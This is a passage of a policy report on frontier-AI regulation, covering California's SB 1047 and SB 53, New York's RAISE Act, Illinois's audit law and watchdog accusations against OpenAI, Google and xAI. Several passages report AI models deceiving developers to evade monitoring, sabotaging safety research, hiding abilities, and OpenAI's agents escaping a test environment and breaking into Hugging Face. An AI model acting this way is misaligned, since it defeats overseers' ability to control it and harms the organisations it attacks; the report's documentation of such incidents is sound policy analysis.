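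So far the evidence supports SaferAI's view in cases where information is missing. After a year of dialogue, large providers were still reluctant to share information, but the AI Accountability Lab found that many more companies had published training-data summaries by the time the enforcement powers began. The approaching fines probably contributed, although companies may have been working towards that date anyway. Every company replied to the AI Office's formal requests.

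The case for early fines over inadequate safeguards is weaker. Anyone can check whether a summary is missing, but the Commission would need technical evidence to prove that a company failed to reduce a systemic risk, and it was still building the facilities to gather its own. It could reasonably penalise companies now for withholding required information, and take longer over cases about the quality of their safety work. Touzet's six months end in early February 2027. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin before then, but some cases under the Digital Services Act have gone on for years.

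## What the states enacted, vetoed and weakened

State legislators proposed much stricter duties for AI developers than the ones they eventually settled on. California's first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but neither ban survived. The drafts show what legislators, governors and companies could accept at the time, but not whether the surviving duties make AI safer or whether the abandoned ones would have.

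### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, lists SB 1047's main duties. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against cyberattacks, and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm. An independent auditor would have checked compliance. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set the auditing standards and updated the definition of covered models.

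According to CSIS, the shutdown duty was one of the bill's most controversial parts, and the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contain nothing like it. Its nickname, the "kill switch", overstates its scope. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes it as applying to models that companies directly control, so a developer would not have had to disable copies that others had already downloaded.

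SB 1047 would also have required owners of large computing clusters to evaluate whether a customer intended to train a covered model. The federal government had proposed a similar requirement for cloud companies with foreign customers.

A developer whose model caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent risk to public safety could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat offence. The state's Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders.

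Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to using cost and the number of computations to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". Sara Hooker had made much the same argument about compute thresholds that year.

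Newsom also objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. That is a good argument about errors in medicine or hiring, where the harm depends on the setting. It is less convincing for the risks the bill was mainly about, because a general chatbot could help someone make a weapon even in an ordinary setting.

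Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to regulate alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, an even more direct measure of size. His objection to judging models by size therefore can't fully explain the veto. The duties each bill imposed probably mattered more. A crude threshold does less damage when crossing it means publishing documents than when it can lead to a ban, so the two decisions can be reconciled.

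### How SB 53 shrank before it passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. The group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and emphasised independent evaluation. Wiener's SB 53 adopted some of these recommendations in what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "a very light-touch approach".

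The first version of SB 53 did not require outside evaluation. Wiener added the requirement in July 2025, according to CSIS, but the legislature passed the bill without it. The audits would not have started until 2030, according to the committee's analysis. The final law only requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties and to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model.

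The amendments printed on 5 September 2025 removed a good deal else in order to meet opponents' concerns:

- The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The Attorney General lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covered.
- Assessments of the risks from a company's internal use of its models became confidential. An earlier draft would have made them public.
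- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, so the law doesn't protect outside testers who report a danger.

The law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million and ties the amount to the severity of the violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the legislature didn't include that.

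The trade groups had a better argument about the revenue test. They pointed out that a small company could build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's own experts had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size for the same reason. The experts also worried that such thresholds might catch large companies that were only experimenting with AI. That doesn't apply to SB 53, because the law covers only companies that also train a model using more than 10^26 operations. But a company with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

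Anthropic supported SB 53. It told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, and that without a legal requirement, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety work and disclosure. By this account, the law would preserve existing practices, which is harder to observe than introducing new ones. Anthropic's support also suggests that it expected the law to place little burden on it.

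The main surviving duty is the safety framework, in which a large frontier developer must explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, but the company must follow its own framework and can face a penalty if it doesn't. It can change a commitment it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

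The legislature also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident is any of four things:

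- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

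Only the last of these covers a near miss. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but nobody had yet been harmed, the first item would not require the developer to report the theft to Cal OES. The 15-day deadline therefore matters less than it seems to, because it doesn't apply to many of the events a regulator would want to hear about early. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

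### New York's two versions of the RAISE Act

New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act by a near-unanimous vote on 12 June 2025, according to Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. That version was considerably stricter than the law that will take effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deploying a model included using it inside the company, except to develop or evaluate models or to comply with the law. A developer also had to keep records of its safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The Attorney General could demand to see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

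The bill also dealt with distillation, which the final state laws do not address. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any smaller model distilled from one if the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Safety incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. An event counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The penalty was up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

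CSIS reports that the bill's first version required an independent audit and met fierce opposition. The version passed in June had already dropped that requirement. It also doesn't protect whistleblowers, although the California committee, working from an earlier version, said the bill did.

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains that the governor agrees to sign the original bill, and legislative leaders then introduce a second bill with the changes she wants. The legislature is not required to pass the second bill, but it has never broken such a deal. Governor Kathy Hochul has used this procedure for about one bill in seven. When she signed the RAISE Act, she complained in a memorandum that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according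 to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The second bill replaced the June text with a version of California's law. As introduced by the New York State Senate (2026), the new transparency and reporting rules do not ban deployment, require developers to keep repeatable test records or cover distilled models below the threshold. Incidents are reportable only if they meet California's definition. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Developers will therefore report faster than in California, but about far fewer events than the June version covered. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* adds that the maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

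The final law is stronger than the June bill in a few respects. It requires a transparency report for each new model and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, neither of which the June bill required. It adds a model's escape from human control to the list of catastrophic risks, and lowers the number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk catastrophic from 100 to more than 50. It also drops the $100 million cost test. As chips become cheaper, a company might train a model with more than 10^26 operations for $60 million. The final law would cover that company, which the June bill would not have done, but would impose only the basic duties if the company's revenue is $500 million or less.

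On a literal reading of the June text, its ban on risky deployments may have been in force for about a week before it was replaced. The text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Alston & Bird dates Hochul's signature to 19 December 2025, which puts the ninetieth day at 19 March 2026, and she signed the amendments on 27 March. Nobody is known to have enforced the ban, and lawyers were already giving 1 January 2027 as the starting date when Hochul signed the original.

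### Illinois and the return of the audit

Illinois enacted the duty that California and New York had dropped. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill had been idle for more than a year when a senator filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had also proposed a broader bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined audits of large developers with child-protection duties for chatbot companies.

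Capitol News Illinois reported that later amendments to SB 315 addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the contents of audits, protected companies' proprietary information, and delayed the starting date from 2027 to 2028. They also made clear that private citizens cannot sue under the law.

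The near-unanimous votes show that mandatory audits were politically possible in 2026. It isn't clear what had changed since 2025. CSIS says concern about frontier AI grew in Washington after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April, and Illinois legislators may have become more concerned too. The long delay and trade-secret protections probably also made the bill easier to accept.

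Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

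The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material departures from the law, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. This makes the audit more public than audits under the White House accord of September 2026, in which auditors report to a committee of the company's board.

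The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to establish whether a company reported every incident it should have. The company also writes its own framework, so an auditor can find that it complied fully with a weak one. An audit should still reveal whether a company does what it has promised, which outsiders can rarely check from the published documents alone.

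Illinois also does not require a framework until 2028, but the delay makes little practical difference because California already requires one from the same companies.

Illinois also protects whistleblowers, which New York does not. It requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report. California's SB 53 already requires both, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as an advance on California.

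The Illinois law leaves each developer to find its own auditor and provides no register or licence for auditors. Two California bills from 2025 proposed state oversight of those who assess AI systems, but neither became law that year. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and that developers of certified models receive some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, and allowing the public to report misconduct.

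### Which duties survived

The table follows each duty from the drafts to the final law. The California column includes SB 1047.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | In SB 1047; dropped | In the June 2025 version; dropped | Not included |
| Be able to shut a model down | In SB 1047; dropped | Not included | Not included |
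| Independent audit | In SB 1047 and a 2025 draft of SB 53; dropped | In the first version; dropped | Yearly from 2028 |
| Publish a safety framework | Survived | Survived | From 2028 |
| Publish a transparency report for each new model | Survived | Added in 2026 | From 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days; definition narrowed | Within 72 hours; definition narrowed | Within 72 hours; California's definition |
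| Protect whistleblowers | Employees only; contractors dropped | In an early version; dropped | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million; $10 million in an earlier draft | $1 million, then $3 million; previously $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. The table largely supports this, with Illinois's mandatory audit as the main exception. A Michigan bill would also require audits, but CSIS reported in mid-2026 that it was not close to approval.

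### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In June 2025, while New York's Senate was voting on the RAISE Act, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package. Congress dropped the moratorium, but a month later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended limiting federal AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective. It also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work.

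The executive order of December 2025 went further by creating the task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it also outlined possible limits on funding for states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a statute from Congress or a court ruling. In an analysis that ran to June 2026, CSIS still described a federal law on frontier models as only a possibility. KPMG was uncertain in August about the task force's plans, which suggests that the federal government had not yet sued over any of the three state laws.

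Federal pressure did not stop the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois passed its stricter law two months after the White House recommendations. The order could have encouraged New York to weaken its law, but Hochul gave a different reason, and observers had expected since June that she would bargain over the bill.

California and New York can allow a developer to meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois goes further and lets a developer satisfy the parts of its Act that a designated federal standard covers by following that standard. The federal standard must include independent audits at least as strict as the state's, so the voluntary accord of September 2026, which lets each company choose its own method, would probably not qualify.

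The clearest repeal of a state duty came when New York replaced its own June 2025 text. California's duties remained in force in late 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws were still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

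## What developers published and reported under California's law

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a safety framework designed for laws of this kind, but the number of confidential reports companies have filed with the state is not public. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law with several model releases. OpenAI denies this, and the Attorney General's office has declined to say whether it is investigating.

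### Frameworks and release documents

Unlike New York and Illinois, California doesn't require large frontier developers to file a statement identifying themselves, so outsiders have to work out who is covered from companies' own remarks and from estimates of training compute. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reported in October 2025 that outside analysts estimated that only a few models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major laboratories to cross that threshold soon. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based.

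The table lists what each company has published alongside Epoch AI's compute estimates and Carnegie's remark about DeepSeek. Where an entry is "not checked", the company may or may not have published something.

| Developer | Outside evidence of a model above 10^26 | Accepts that SB 53 covers it | Framework for the law | Documents with 2026 frontier releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, on a speculative estimate | Yes | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | Says it publishes system cards with new models; individual releases not checked |
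| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, possibly | Says it complies with the law | Frontier Governance Framework, 27 May 2026; earlier position unclear | System cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra; contents disputed |
| Google | None in mid-2025 | Not checked | Not checked; has its own Frontier Safety Framework | Model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro; relied on an older model's evaluation for a Deep Think update |
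| xAI | Grok-3 and Grok 4 | Not checked | Not checked; published a voluntary framework in August 2025 | Not checked |
| Meta | None in mid-2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Microsoft | None in mid-2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Amazon | None in mid-2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| DeepSeek | Below the threshold in October 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

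A system card, or model card, describes a new model, how the developer tested it and what the tests found. Developers published these cards voluntarily before SB 53, and Anthropic regards its own as the kind of disclosure that the law now requires.

Anthropic has been the clearest about its position. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published thirteen days before the law took effect, it wrote that frontier developers, including itself, should be transparent about catastrophic risks. It said that its new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. As a result, if Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, the Attorney General could not penalise it for failing to follow its SB 53 framework, although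 a materially false statement about the promise might still be a violation.

OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, almost five months after California's duty to publish a framework began. Before then it had an older document, the Preparedness Framework. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking that framework, the company answered that it was complying with SB 53. OpenAI therefore probably treated the Preparedness Framework as its framework for the law, at least until May, but it is not established whether it had formally designated that document.

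Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have revenue far above $500 million, so whether the law covers them depends on whether they have a model above 10^26 operations. Epoch's mid-2025 list had no such model from these companies, but it is more than a year old, and the law can cover a company from the start of a training run, before any release. The Carnegie Endowment reported that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the compute threshold, even though US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

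### Reports that only the state sees

Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, runs a secure online portal for the confidential reports. According to the portal's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, and large frontier developers can submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

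These summaries are due every three months unless a developer tells Cal OES in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. If the seven American companies in the table were all covered and all kept to three months, they would owe about 28 summaries for 2026. The number could be much lower, because some of the companies may not be covered and any of them may have chosen a longer interval. The law also requires a summary of "any assessment", which suggests that a company with no new assessment might have little to send. Cal OES gives no figures on its page, and no count of the summaries or extract from one is known to be public.

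The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know the information. This makes sense for documents that might describe a laboratory's weaknesses, but it prevents other state officials from routinely comparing the summaries with what the companies publish.

An incident report can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These requirements don't include identifying the model or describing what the developer has changed since. The EU's Code of Practice requires follow-up reports, but the AI Office still had to question OpenAI and Anthropic again in November. Cal OES would also have to question developers if it wanted to know more.

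A developer can report only what it has noticed. In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a partial remedy. It called for California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a reversal because OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, but that bill was SB 1047, so OpenAI was not contradicting an earlier position on SB 53. A monitoring duty would help Cal OES only if the definition of a reportable incident also covered what the monitoring found.

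No incident report has become public either. In the only known official remark about a particular event, the state said that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Cal OES's first anonymised annual report on incidents is due from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Attorney General must begin a separate annual report at the same time on employees' disclosures under the law's whistleblower provisions. The law covers so few developers that almost any detail about an incident could reveal the company involved, so Cal OES may be able to publish little more than totals. These would still be useful if they separated developers' reports from the public's. The reporting duty covers incidents, so Cal OES could comply without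 disclosing how many internal-use summaries it received.

### How the law is enforced

Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The National Law Review adds that the law gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance. A watchdog that finds an apparent breach can still publish it or complain to the state.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so a court would have to find more than one violation to impose the penalties of several million dollars that some press accounts mention. No court has yet decided how to count violations, for example by release, by missing assessment or by the length of the breach.

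Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. These plans show a general intention to enforce the laws, but they are not evidence that anyone has examined a particular framework.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

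The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the release as the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating is for models that could facilitate significant cyber harm, especially if automated or used at scale.

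OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with a High cyber rating, to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had also violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

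OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to operate independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in OpenAI's tests, and internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intended meaning in the system card.

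Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article written from the Midas Project's point of view, that the AI commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable substitutes.

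An outsider can't settle the argument about autonomy, because it depends on tests and expert judgements inside OpenAI. The timing of the clarification is easier to judge, and it was bad practice even if a court would accept OpenAI's reading. SB 53 allowed OpenAI to correct the sentence before it released the model. Instead, OpenAI explained the sentence in the system card for the first model to which it applied, and under that explanation the company did not have to add safeguards.

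In its reported replies, OpenAI did not argue that the law did not apply to the release because GPT-5.3-Codex was below the threshold of 10^26 operations. If true, that might have been its simplest defence. No public estimate shows that the model exceeded the threshold, and on Epoch's estimates GPT-5, released six months earlier, was probably below it. Perhaps GPT-5.3-Codex was above the threshold, or OpenAI preferred not to discuss its compute.

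The law's ban on false statements has an exception for good faith, according to the committee analysis for the California State Assembly. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably misread its own framework, its public claim to have complied might therefore be lawful. But the exception concerns statements, and wouldn't obviously excuse a failure to apply safeguards that the framework required.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It is not established whether the accusation led to one. The issue came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) for models it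 used internally on a large scale.

### The risk tiers missing from later releases

The Midas Project made a broader accusation in September 2026, this time based on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. In that document, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

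Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations. If a court treated each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

OpenAI again said that it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It described the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On this view, the newer framework describes OpenAI's existing safety process in legal terms and doesn't create a second process for each release.

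That answer is reasonable for some of the risks. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, so readers of the system card knew the company considered the model very dangerous in that respect and would have learned little more from a tier number. The answer doesn't work for loss of control if the Midas Project is right that the framework contains no assessment of it. The legal case also seems strongest for loss of control, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's escape from its developer's control but not manipulation by itself.

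This accusation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can search a system card for a tier. A missing tier doesn't prove that OpenAI never assigned one. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a transparency report must summarize the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control and left out the result, it would need a good reason, such as a permitted redaction. If it made no assessment, it seems to have broken a promise in its own framework.

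Forlini treats OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework as the policy that SB 53 requires, while Mondaq calls it a voluntary governance structure designed to align with the state laws. It matters which document is legally binding, because a company should not be able to satisfy the duty to publish with one document and then judge its releases only by another. Until a court or the Attorney General says so, however, OpenAI can argue that its two frameworks form a single system.

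### Google and xAI

Gallagher describes a similar dispute involving Google. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

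The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, users had access to the model for a week before its model card appeared.

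If that inference is right, the model card was a week late, because SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. But nobody outside Google is known to have shown that Gemini 3.1 Pro exceeded 10^26 operations, and Gallagher accuses Google of evading its own policy, not of violating California law. The test scores are good evidence of a large improvement in performance but weaker evidence of a new underlying model, since a reasoning mode can also score higher by computing for longer.

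xAI offers a clearer example of a company disregarding its own rule, but from before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. xAI explained that the model was for coding and that the threshold therefore did not apply. If a large frontier developer did the same with a frontier model today, the Attorney General could seek a penalty, provided that the rule was part of the framework it had published for the law.

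### Whether the state can check what it is told

Gallagher's main criticism is that SB 53 makes companies' promises legally binding but appoints no one to check them. Each company writes its own standards, tests its own models and decides whether the results meet them. No independent body can settle a disagreement such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before the company releases the model to the public.

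Self-assessment is a problem even if everyone involved is honest. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic found a dangerous capability, the policy could have forced it to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. OpenAI faced the same kind of incentive in February, when it found that one of its models lacked autonomy and that finding determined whether the model needed further safeguards.

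The penalties probably don't change this incentive much. Gallagher cites reports from early 2026 that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken a safety law could hurt the company more, through lost customers and political trust, but someone would first have to establish the violation.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security, among other reasons, which makes their documents harder to check. The Cal OES portal accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries, but its page lists no way to submit an unredacted framework or transparency report, so California officials seem to start with the same redacted text as everyone else. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives signatories' unredacted frameworks. California's Attorney General could presumably demand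 the full documents in an investigation, but would need some reason to open one.

An employee could supply that reason, because employees can know whether promised safeguards exist, which outsiders cannot learn from a system card. The law protects employees who disclose information because they reasonably believe that their company is endangering the public or violating SB 53, but it does not protect outside testers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who was eligible for protection.

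Mandatory audits would help, but Gallagher doubts that they would be enough while companies write the standards. Gallagher prefers the American system for company accounts, in which an expert non-profit board writes the standards and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which government would define the results it wanted and government-licensed private bodies would compete to develop technical methods for achieving them.

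Others regard the law's lack of fixed standards as an advantage. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argued that the technology was changing too fast for policymakers to define best practices. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Bailey (2026) considers mandatory disclosure the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow and because disclosure laws hold developers to their safety commitments.

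The disputes over OpenAI partly support Bailey. The Midas Project could identify both alleged breaches because OpenAI had published its promises and its system cards, and anyone could compare them. Under SB 53, breaking those promises may violate the law, not just a voluntary policy. But outsiders can check only what a company publishes. They can spot a missing tier, but not an inaccurate test result, an absent safeguard in an internal system or an incident that nobody reported. Disclosure also doesn't hold a developer to its promises unless the Attorney General is willing to act.

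On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law. It describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for future policy, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and government bodies then verify what the companies claim. This sounds more optimistic than Gallagher's account, but for now the state relies on trust much more than on verification. The guide concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

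More than ten months after the law took effect, Ziosi and colleagues still described California as at the beginning of implementation. The choices they discuss include which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident information. These choices will determine whether the documents are useful. For example, if the state accepts a general description of a company's process as a framework, the Attorney General will rarely find a specific promise the company has broken.

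The group that wrote the guide also shows how few people specialise in this work. One member has since joined Cal OES, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, now works at Anthropic. Cal OES will need people who can tell a thorough risk assessment from a superficial one, and the companies it oversees recruit from the same small field.

Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions annually, but the legislature would have to act separately to change what developers must report or to assign someone to check the reports.

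## Company safety documents before and after the laws

Since mid-2025, when the first legal duties to manage severe risks were about to take effect, the largest American developers have rewritten their safety documents or added new ones. The newer documents cover more risks and describe how the companies respond to incidents. But by mid-2026, several had weakened their strongest promise, which was to stop training or releasing a model they could not make safe enough.

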